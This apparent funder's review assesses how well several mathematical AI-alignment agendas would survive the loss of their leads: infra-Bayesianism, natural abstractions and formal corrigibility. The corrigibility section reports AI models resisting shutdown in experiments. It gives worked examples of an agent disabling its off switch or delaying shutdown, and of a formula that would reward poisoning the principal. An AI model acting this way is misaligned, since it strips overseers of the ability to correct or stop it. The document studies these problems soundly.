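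The October 2026 paper gives a fast algorithm for one special case. Kosoy had put the lack of a fast algorithm down mainly to nobody having got around to finding one, and for this case that was about right. Kosoy and Pathak consider an agent that chooses a point in a ball and observes an outcome in another ball, where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that represents the combinations of action and outcome it has found to be possible. It plays the action with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the outcomes don't fit. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a fixed factor, so few are needed. The learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows like the square root of T, which is close to the best possible.

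Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast algorithm. For example, the problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This is a very natural case, because the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes is a simplex.

AI models are also changing the work. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the paper's hardness results themselves, along with a weaker regret bound that grew like T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to T^(1/2). A successor could presumably get the same kind of help, which would make the agenda easier to continue. But the two researchers had already chosen the problem, found a first solution and written the notes, so this is only weak evidence that someone without Kosoy's judgement could do as well.

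### Who does the work, and who pays

In the 2020 posts, Appel and Kosoy write that Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems", while Appel wrote everything up and filled in the proof sketches. They add that the posts wouldn't exist without both of them. The theory therefore depended heavily on Kosoy at the start, though Appel's share of the ideas may well have grown since.

Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years when AXRP (2021) interviewed her, so she has other career options. On her forum profile, she describes herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, and a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa. She says her doctoral research is the same work she does for CORAL and ALTER. The October 2026 paper still lists her at the Technion and CORAL. People often change jobs when they finish a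 PhD, so a funder should ask when she expects to finish and what she plans to do next.

Appel's position is less clear. The 2025 regret paper lists Appel at CORAL, but Appel isn't an author of the 2026 paper. Appel may still be there, since few researchers are on every paper their group writes. Arb counted Gergely Szücs among the agenda's people in 2025, but there is no recent public sign of what Szücs is working on. Vinayak Pathak gives CORAL as his only affiliation. The group may therefore have three active researchers, or still only two if Pathak arrived as Appel left. Kosoy could confirm the number by email.

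Pathak's arrival also suggests that a funder shouldn't judge CORAL's growth by its failed Manifund request alone. Kosoy asked there for about a year of salary, overheads and conference travel, though the page shows no target sum. She raised nothing, but in their 2026 paper she and Pathak thank two funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving wasn't among the five sources in the request. So CORAL seems to have found money elsewhere and gained a researcher, although nothing public shows that Pathak filled the post Kosoy had advertised.

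### A test by outsiders

In May 2026 a group with no stated connection to Kosoy tested the theory in simulations. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The group had fourteen equal co-authors and a mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. They worked within SPAR, a mentorship programme that paid for the project.

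They first confirmed that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its infradistribution has a single member. They then gave it two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme case, and some chose badly. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm, so this experiment shows little advantage over a sensible Bayesian.

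The agent also solved Newcomb's problem, with $10 at stake in the closed box and $1 in the open one. It took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But it had complete information about the payoffs and the predictor, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment includes a trap. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to this at all.

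| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's because it kept avoiding an arm that was usually harmless.

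The prior also had to be very wrong for the Bayesian to fail. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped arm adds about 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would therefore avoid that arm if it assigned a risky world a probability above about 4%. This makes infra-Bayesian caution more useful to a designer who fears missing a danger altogether than to one who can already give it a modest probability.

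### Would real AI systems fit the theory?

David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, doubts that it would describe the AI systems people worry about. Kosoy intends the theory as a standard of rational belief and choice that improves on Bayesianism and that very capable agents might come to meet. Matolcsi could easily imagine that the first AI systems able to destroy the world would not be very coherent by any such standard. He noted that real systems could at best approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal, as is also true of the Bayesian one. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal better would still give useful insights into systems that approximate it.

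That is plausible, since engineers learn a lot from idealised models. But infra-Bayesianism is attractive for its guarantees, and an agent that follows the rules only approximately may lose them. The 2026 hardness results add to this worry, because they show that for some fairly simple sets of hypotheses no efficient agent is likely to achieve low regret. Defenders of the agenda would have to show that approximate agents keep some weaker guarantee, or that realistic hypotheses are among the tractable cases. There is little direct evidence yet for either Matolcsi's doubt or Kosoy's reply.

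### What would survive

If Kosoy and her colleagues stopped, the theory's foundations would survive, because philosophers and statisticians had developed credal sets long before 2020. Kosoy and Pathak credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability. They also cite broadly similar work by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David on learners whose hypotheses allow several answers. Learning theorists would therefore probably keep proving results of this kind, though they might have no interest in applying them to alignment.

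Knowledge of infradistributions is less secure. The 2020 posts were difficult from the start, and adamShimi, who wrote an explainer, called them very dense and hard to understand fully. Their authors now advise newcomers to read Gelb's series, which covers credal sets, what an agent can learn with them, and Newcomb-like problems. But they also say the old posts, whose notation they call obsolete, contain results that appear nowhere else.

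In a later comment, one author wrote that they could now explain much of the theory better from scratch and were working on a "living textbook" to do it. They gave the example of the Nirvana trick, which had once seemed a strange hack but now followed naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics. The note at the top of the posts refers readers to Gelb and not to a living textbook, so some of this clearer understanding may still be tacit.

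The simulations by Aryal and colleagues are the best evidence that outsiders can use the written material. They drew on the 2020 posts and on Gelb, and they published their code. But their agent handles only one-step decisions with a small number of hypotheses, and they didn't need to extend the theory to build it. Their work suggests that a capable newcomer could learn the basics without Kosoy's help. It is much weaker evidence that the newcomer would know which theorem to try to prove next.

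If Kosoy left now, the ideas most likely to be lost would be those she has not yet turned into papers. A successor would have the least written material on topics outside infra-Bayesianism. The three papers since 2025 all concern infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave part of the world unspecified. Two other focus areas in her funding request are how learners exploit regularities made of smaller parts and how agents reason about their own reasoning. Her list of posts includes one from 2023 on a compositional language for hypotheses, but none of the three recent papers develops it.

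## Natural abstractions

John Wentworth studies whether agents that have learned to predict the same world will have formed the same concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarising the information from one part of the world that is relevant far away. He hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind, human or artificial, will end up with roughly the same ones.

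If Wentworth is right, a capable AI system probably contains something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and researchers could find it. His plan for alignment relies on this. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's planning towards it.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of his yearly progress reports, Wentworth illustrates the hypothesis with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision only doubled it, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the velocity after 30 collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Almost everything an observer knew about the starting state soon becomes useless for prediction, except quantities that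 stay the same, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or a superintelligence could therefore predict the gas's behavior no better than a human physicist who knows those three quantities.

A sceptic could object that the observer still chooses which details are too fine to track. This choice doesn't matter much for a gas, because no observer can track the details for long, but it matters more for a concept like "chair". Chairs vary a lot physically, and what unites them is that one person can sit on them, so an AI system without a body might have little use for the concept.

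Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to everyday evidence for the hypothesis in *Natural Latents*. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Different neural networks also seem to form similar internal representations. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because people took the pictures and wrote the text the networks learned from.

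### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature behind the motion of many molecules. Wentworth and David Lorell, his main collaborator, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
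- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas. An observer can estimate it from either region, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one region's molecules by studying the other's.

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a machine picks the letter A or B at random and prints it on two tickets. It then prints a random digit from 0 to 9 on each ticket, picked separately. Here are three candidates for a latent that summarises what the tickets share.

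| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The letter | Yes | Yes |
| The letter and the first ticket's digit | Yes | No |
| Nothing at all | No | Yes |

Before anyone looks, the chance that the second ticket reads A7 is 5%. Seeing an A on the first ticket raises it to 10%, so the tickets carry information about each other. But once someone knows the letter is A, the chance is 10% whether or not they look at the first ticket, so the letter mediates between the tickets. The letter is also redundant, because anyone can read it off either ticket. The letter together with the first ticket's digit would not be redundant, because nobody could work out that digit from the second ticket.

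### When one agent can translate another's concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy and is therefore natural.

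The tickets show why. Suppose Alice's latent is the letter, and Bob's latent sometimes leaves the letter uncertain. The letters on the tickets always match, so Bob could still learn something about one ticket by seeing the other, even after taking his latent into account. His latent would then fail mediation, which contradicts the assumption, so it must determine the letter.

For the other direction, Bob can use either whole ticket as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each ticket on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

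The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob uses the whole first ticket as his latent, he can work out Alice's letter, but Alice can't work out his digit. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version, in which small violations of the conditions cause only small failures of translation. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The second batch reveals the first batch's majority almost perfectly, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. Most of that uncertainty comes from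 coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

The theorem is about translation and does not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis. Many pairs of things have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts share something that always matches, like the letter, and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that capable minds will tend to use a natural latent where one exists. It is the smallest latent that mediates between the parts, so representing it is useful to a system that can pass on only a little information. Even if a function from an AI system's latents to a human concept exists, it could be very hard to find.

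### What outside reviewers could check

Outsiders wrote two reviews of the agenda in 2023, before natural latents existed. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave a long account of its claims and theorems, and argued that the proofs fell well short of the main claims, partly because they covered only idealised limits. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had studied the work the year before, was harsher. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. He also called his own review half-assed and thought the one by Chan, Lang and Jenner was better overall.

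The forum index page *natural abstraction* dates the longer review to March 2023 and the first full presentation of natural latents to that December. In that presentation, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the new framework handled approximation well, which had been a major gap. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth called approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics and said natural latents had basically solved it. The criticism about idealised limits is therefore largely out of date, but it was a good one, because outsiders had found a weakness that the lead himself considered serious.

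The complaint that the theory doesn't do much is harder to answer. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months around the start of 2024 trying to build an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside a network that generates pictures, and let users change things a person would recognise, such as the position of someone's head. A working editor would have let people judge the theory without following the mathematics. They chose the easiest method at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the project that Wentworth called it "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

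Readers of the 2025 update were still divided. One thought natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", and called the theory probably useless. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. Yet the first reader ranked Wentworth third among writers on the philosophy of alignment, and the second thought he was very likely in the top ten for publicly displayed understanding of the alignment problem. A funder who hears Wentworth praised should therefore ask whether the praise is for the researcher or the theory.

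Both critics also doubted the last step of the plan, redirecting an AI system towards a human concept. One argued that love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI system might not form those concepts naturally. The other argued that a mind's values are spread throughout it, with no single place where somebody could write in a new goal. A third commenter replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests that the ability to plan is fairly separate from the goals it serves. The second critic accepted this for ten minutes of work on a maths problem but not for a lifetime, because a person would sooner or later ask why they were doing it. A proof about latents can't resolve this dispute, which matters a lot for the agenda's value.

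Outsiders can check the agenda's proofs. The main argument for the case of two parts of the world is a few paragraphs long, and the 2025 paper includes the code for the coin calculation. Outsiders have had much less success agreeing on what the results are worth, even after long study.

### From a theorem to a search

In the 2025 update, Wentworth reported that the main focus had moved on from natural latents, which he called perhaps the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. He and Lorell were now looking for the next foothold, work he described as "wide open, very exploratory".

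They are searching from two directions. In the first, they start with physical systems and try to work out what makes some descriptions of them better than others. Natural latents help identify which information a good description keeps, but are much less help in working out how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. For the gas, natural latents might identify energy, volume and the number of molecules, but not the gas law that relates them. The second direction starts with minds. A researcher would train several neural networks on images of the physical world and look for regularities in how the networks represent what they have learned. Wentworth says they understand this side less well.

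A theorem is much easier to hand over than a search like this. Somebody who takes over the translation theorem gets its definitions, assumptions and proof, and could start by weakening one of the assumptions, while a successor in the search gets a list of questions, some of which may be mistaken.

Wentworth asks why almost every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consists of components joined by lines. He hopes the answer will reveal something general about high-level descriptions of the world. A commenter suggested that people can't follow many interactions at once, so they don't bother to draw systems that have them. For instance, nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If the commenter is right, researchers who studied the question would learn more about human limits than about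 the world. Wentworth may have a good reply to this objection, but a successor would want to hear it before spending a year on the problem.

A successor would also need to know about failed attempts. The 2024 update mentions several results that Wentworth and Lorell hadn't written up, including a version of the second law of thermodynamics and improvements to the theory of natural latents. It also mentions many small investigations that led to nothing they could explain. In 2025, Wentworth pointed readers to an earlier essay for a rough idea of what the next step might be in the part of the work that starts with minds, but warned that the essay's approach was probably wrong. A reader would have to guess which parts of it to keep, though Wentworth presumably knows.

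Wentworth's yearly plans reduce the risk somewhat, because a funder can see from them what he is working on, what he has dropped and how his confidence has changed. He usually publishes them around the end of the year, so a 2026 edition may appear soon.

### Who could continue it

Lorell is the obvious person to ask first. Wentworth estimated in 2024 that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. If that is right, losing Lorell would cut Wentworth's output by about two thirds, so the agenda would suffer badly even if Wentworth stayed. The estimate doesn't measure what Lorell could do alone. He is an author of the 2025 theorem, but that doesn't show which ideas were his.

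In the same update, Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects. He had largely given up hope that alignment would soon become a mature field whose other researchers would speed up progress. He and Lorell thought they needed to become another three or four times as productive to be on track. Hiring more people like Lorell might achieve that. Better experiments might too, but they would leave the agenda as dependent on the two of them as before.

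The 2025 paper's acknowledgments list the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are also among CORAL's funders. If both funds lost interest in mathematical alignment research, two of the agendas in this report could suffer at once.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is the closest alternative. Eisenstat also wants to explain which latents a mind should use, but he starts from compression, or describing many variables briefly, and scores different sets of latents for the same data. Abram Demski, who studies how agents can trust their successors and other agents, has hope that researchers will soon be able to define concepts such as agency and corrigibility precisely. He wrote in *understanding trust project update* (2026) that most of that hope comes from Eisenstat's theory.

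Condensation also seems to be attracting readers willing to explain it to others. Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, reports that several people found Eisenstat's paper hard to read, and lists earlier explanations by four other people, including one that connects the theory to natural latents. Counting Harwood, who adds a close reading, five people besides Eisenstat have publicly worked through at least part of the theory.

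Eisenstat shouldn't count as an independent contributor to Wentworth's agenda. He has his own definitions and theorems, and there is no sign that he would take up Wentworth's search if Wentworth stopped. But a funder who cares mainly about the underlying question, whether different minds form concepts that others can understand, would lose less than the number of contributors to the agenda implies, because some of that research would continue under another name.

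The case for Fernando Rosas is weaker. The Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry lists a 2025 talk of his on identifying abstractions, which is evidence that he shares the interest but not that he plans to extend natural latents. Dovetail Research, the five-person group that McAleese counted under agent foundations, is also working on abstraction. *Convergence of abstractions* describes Dovetail's own algorithmic theory as one of the group's research directions and Wentworth's theory as another agenda with a similar purpose. Dovetail's researchers might learn Wentworth's theory quickly, but they would have to give up some of their own work to continue it.

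That leaves two people who clearly carry the agenda, and possibly only one who could set its direction.

### An apprentice's experience

Gretta Duleba may become a third. On 1 January 2026 she began studying alignment full time, working with Wentworth on natural abstractions, and she left MIRI around the same time. She has a background in computer science and software engineering. At MIRI she ran the communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Eliezer Yudkowsky write, edit and launch his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

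Teaching Duleba is a side job for Wentworth. She found that a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week of material to think through. If "a few" means three, that is less than a tenth of his working week, a small share for training a possible successor. But she also found that he had many ideas he had never properly written down or explained. Some of her biggest questions had no answer in print, even though he had been publishing on the subject for more than five years and outsiders had written a long guide to his theory.

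She made writing down the missing material one of her tasks for the year. She sees this mostly as preparation for research, though she thinks spelling out the background might expose a flaw or gap and so lead to new ideas.

Duleba's first technical post proposed a set of example concepts for testing the theory. Wentworth and Lorell often use gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, but rarely discuss concepts like friendship or goodness, which matter a lot to people who want to align AI systems with human values. Duleba wanted to test each new piece of mathematics on a wider range of examples, much as programmers run standard tests on new code. An agreed set of hard cases could help a successor considerably, because someone other than Wentworth could then tell whether a new definition works.

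In her second, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, Duleba explains why Wentworth describes minds in terms of probability. She had been frustrated that he treated people as Bayesian reasoners without justifying it. After considering the alternatives at length, she decided his choice was reasonable. When a reader asked about infra-Bayesianism, she said she had looked at it only briefly and had no strong opinion.

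In the same post, Duleba notes that the theorem is limited because natural latents belong to a particular environment, and two agents can expect to share them only if they observe similar things. Language models have mostly observed text written by people and have had little direct contact with the physical world. Duleba also says that experiments on latents are much harder because researchers know little about how minds store many overlapping concepts at once, such as whether they group an orange with balls or with fruit.

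Both posts explain or organise existing ideas, and Duleba wrote that she had done far more studying than new thinking. She isn't yet an independent contributor, and it would be unreasonable to expect that so soon. Someone with more mathematical training might progress faster, but would find the same explanations missing. Her experience suggests that a capable newcomer can learn the agenda with regular access to Wentworth, but that learning it without him would be much slower and some of it might be impossible to recover.

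Duleba was working independently and waiting to hear about a grant application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF expected to announce recommendations for its main 2026 round in September and to give out $10–20 million in the largest track. Whether she got a grant is unclear. SFF also supported Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, so a change in its priorities could leave both the agenda's lead and his apprentice without income.

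## Formal accounts of corrigibility

An AI system can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a job worth 100 points, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off first, leaving it with 0 points. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 70. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 99, so it disables the switch.

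The operators could try to fix this by giving the agent points for stopping. The table shows what the agent would then expect from each choice.

| Points for stopping | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 99 | 0 | Disable |
| 50 | 85 | 99 | 50 | Disable |
| 98 | 99.4 | 99 | 98 | Leave alone |
| 150 | 115 | 99 | 150 | Press |

The agent leaves the switch alone only if the operators offer between about 97 and 100 points. If they offer less, it disables the switch, and if they offer more, it presses the switch itself. The range depends on the job's value, so if the job turned out to be worth 120 points, an agent promised 98 for stopping would go back to disabling the switch.

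Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong made corrigibility a formal research problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures and stays correctable as it changes. Three people now lead separate attempts to solve all or part of this problem. Max Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI system's only goal. Elliott Thornley wants agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. Aran Nayebi gives an agent several safety values that outrank its task.

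### Is shutdown really that hard?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for the problem's difficulty has gaps. One of his targets is a 2024 theorem by Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. Thorstad accepts the proof but points out that it covers a case where nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong. In the example above, suppose a request convinces the agent that carrying on has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 10,000 points. Carrying on is then worth about −100 points and stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops.

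This only works if the agent counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that cares only about its job would learn from the request that its operators are about to press the button, which gives it another reason to disable the button. Thorstad answers that people who think shutdown is hard must show that future agents will care so little about what humans want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

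Experiments haven't settled the matter. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance therefore looks more like confusion about instructions than determined self-preservation. But these models are all more than a year old, and they had little to gain by resisting in this test.

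### Harms: corrigibility as the only goal

Harms calls his agenda CAST, for "corrigibility as singular target". In his overview, *0. CAST* (2024), he argues that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all come from one simple property, corrigibility. A corrigible agent treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to keep its principal, the person or group in charge, able to understand, correct and switch it off. Harms thinks developers should train for this and nothing else, because an agent that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who might interrupt the cure. A purely corrigible agent would work on cancer only because its principal asked it to.

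*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets a strict standard for corrigibility. In its examples, an agent fails if it is told to throw away all the food in a pantry and gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. In both cases, the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. A corrigible AI system is therefore only as safe as the people it obeys, and Harms lists misuse among the main dangers of his plan.

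In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at MIRI, agreed that corrigibility would be an excellent property in an AI system. But Harms expects developers to reach it by finding failures and patching them, and Gillen doesn't think that would work as engineering for such a powerful system. Harms replied that aiming for corrigibility solves one of many problems, and that he would much rather nobody built superintelligence at all.

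Harms was at MIRI in November 2025, and a funder should check that he still is. He describes CAST as independent research that his colleagues there don't necessarily endorse. Ram Potham, an independent researcher in mid-2025, is the first author of the plan for testing CAST, so he is the obvious second person to ask about CAST. Harms also thanks Nathan Helm-Burger for collaborating closely on the original research.

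Potham and Harms planned to compare several ways of training a corrigible language model, repeat the best ones on increasingly large models, and then try to make the resulting models misbehave, but their paper contains no results. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 19 October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers, had followed CAST. He also said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time, and he asked potential collaborators to get in touch.

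Since then, the follow-up linked from Harms's overview has been discussion, including the debate with Gillen, a critique by Harms himself, and posts and comments into March 2026. Experiments may exist elsewhere, and Harms would know who answered his call. One reader who reviewed the agenda wished somebody would check whether its mathematics could be repaired.

### The flaws Harms found in his own agenda

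On 19 November 2025, five days after the debate appeared, Harms published a list of serious flaws in CAST. The worst was that an AI system that maximised his proposed measure of corrigibility would have a reason to ruin the world.

The formula is supposed to measure how much power the AI system leaves its principal. It uses two randomly drawn sets of wishes, one as a yardstick and the other as what the principal really wants. In the first case, the principal gives the order that would suit the yardstick. In the second, they order what they really want. The principal's power is the value of the first outcome minus the value of the second, both judged by the yardstick. If the principal's orders affect the outcome, the result should be positive on average.

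An invented example shows what goes wrong. The principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the yardstick is equally likely to be tea or coffee. The drink that matches the yardstick is worth 1, the other drink 0, and poison −10. An obedient AI system serves whatever the principal orders. A poisoning system can tell what the principal really wants. It serves poison if the order matches that wish, and otherwise serves the drink ordered.

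| | Obedient | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yardstick and real wish match | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Yardstick and real wish differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The poisoning system scores eleven times as high, and a deadlier poison would raise its score further. Since people usually order what they want, the system would poison almost everyone.

The obvious repair is to delete the formula's subtracted term. The obedient system then scores 1 and the poisoning one −4.5. But Harms worried that, with this change, an AI system given an ambiguous order might gather power while it waited for a clearer one, because power helps fulfill most wishes. He rejected the formula and kept it only as a cautionary example.

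Harms's other two criticisms concern the plan for getting to corrigibility. He had pictured an almost-corrigible AI system as a ball near the bottom of a basin, which would roll the rest of the way because the system would help its developers fix it. He now thinks this picture makes the job look too easy, because the next improvement might require a different kind of system, and a change that large could undo the progress. He also expects developers to run out of useful warning signs. They can't safely test whether they have fixed a very powerful AI system by putting it to use, so without a good theory of minds they may remove the signs of a problem without fixing it.

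The flaw makes the formula unusable, but CAST doesn't need the formula. Harms had warned from the start that his mathematics might be wrong. Still, one of the five training methods that Potham and Harms proposed rewards agents for scoring well on a formal measure of corrigibility, and they cited Harms's formula for it. Anyone who followed that suggestion with a capable enough system could have trained it to do harm. The other methods, such as training on examples of corrigible behavior, don't depend on the formula.

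The criticisms of the plan probably matter more, since gradual improvement was the main reason for optimism. Harms still considers corrigibility the least bad target, but he has become more pessimistic about reaching it without better theory. One reviewer disagreed, and thought that the basin picture exaggerated a real advantage and that the lack of warning signs came from current training methods, not from CAST.

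A lead who looks for his own mistakes and publishes them is a good sign for a funder. Harms also added warnings to his old posts, so a successor is unlikely to build on the broken formula. But the formula had been public for 17 months, and none of the other researchers who read it seems to have noticed the problem. Harms knew of no MIRI colleague who had checked it seriously. He came across the problem while working on a toy problem at a reader's request. When an agenda loses a lead who is also its best critic, it loses the person most likely to stop others from relying on a mistake. If Harms had left the agenda in mid-2025, the warning might never have appeared.

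Harms credits Gillen with persuading him about the basin, and Gillen and Wentworth with persuading him about the warning signs. So outsiders can criticise CAST usefully if they spend enough time on it, and paying a good critic for a few weeks costs far less than training a successor. A funder could also ask a strong AI model to look for harmful behaviour that would score well on the formula, since it is so short.

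### Thornley: no preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) has a narrower aim. It seeks a defence that still works if developers have failed to make an AI system either share their aims or dislike resisting shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one ten-hour life to another, but has no preference between any ten-hour life and any twenty-hour life. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

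In the off-switch example, the agent is indifferent about stopping only when the values balance exactly, so any improvement on one side breaks the tie. Thornley avoids this by allowing gaps in the agent's preferences. His example is someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent those choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mints while one mint scored higher than the other. People plausibly have small gaps like this, but a POST agent has them between lives of different lengths, however much better one life is.

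Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely knows when it will stop. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. It acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down. The October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates this with a test question in which a language model has to summarise a legal case and can spend some of its effort on delaying its own shutdown.

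| Choice | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 | 9 | 35% | 5.10 |
| Work on delaying it | 1 | 7 | 75% | 5.50 |

A model that maximised its expected score would try to delay shutdown. A POST agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so it compares a score of 3 with 1 and a score of 9 with 7, and it doesn't try to change when it is shut down.

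To train such agents, the researchers put them through the same task many times and lower the reward for repeating a length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for collecting coins of value c as:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many earlier attempts had the length the agent has just chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. They set λ to 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the shorter length ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the normal reward if it chooses that length again, and 1.69 times the normal reward if it switches. It can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

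Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first got this to work with simple agents moving around a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks on unfamiliar grids and to language models. In the October revision, they trained four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They measured how evenly each model chose between two shutdown times, on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a three-to-one split scores about 0.81. Models trained in the ordinary way scored below 0.06, and those trained with the new reward scored 0.65 to 0.88. The models trained with the new reward showed almost no loss of quality for the length they chose.

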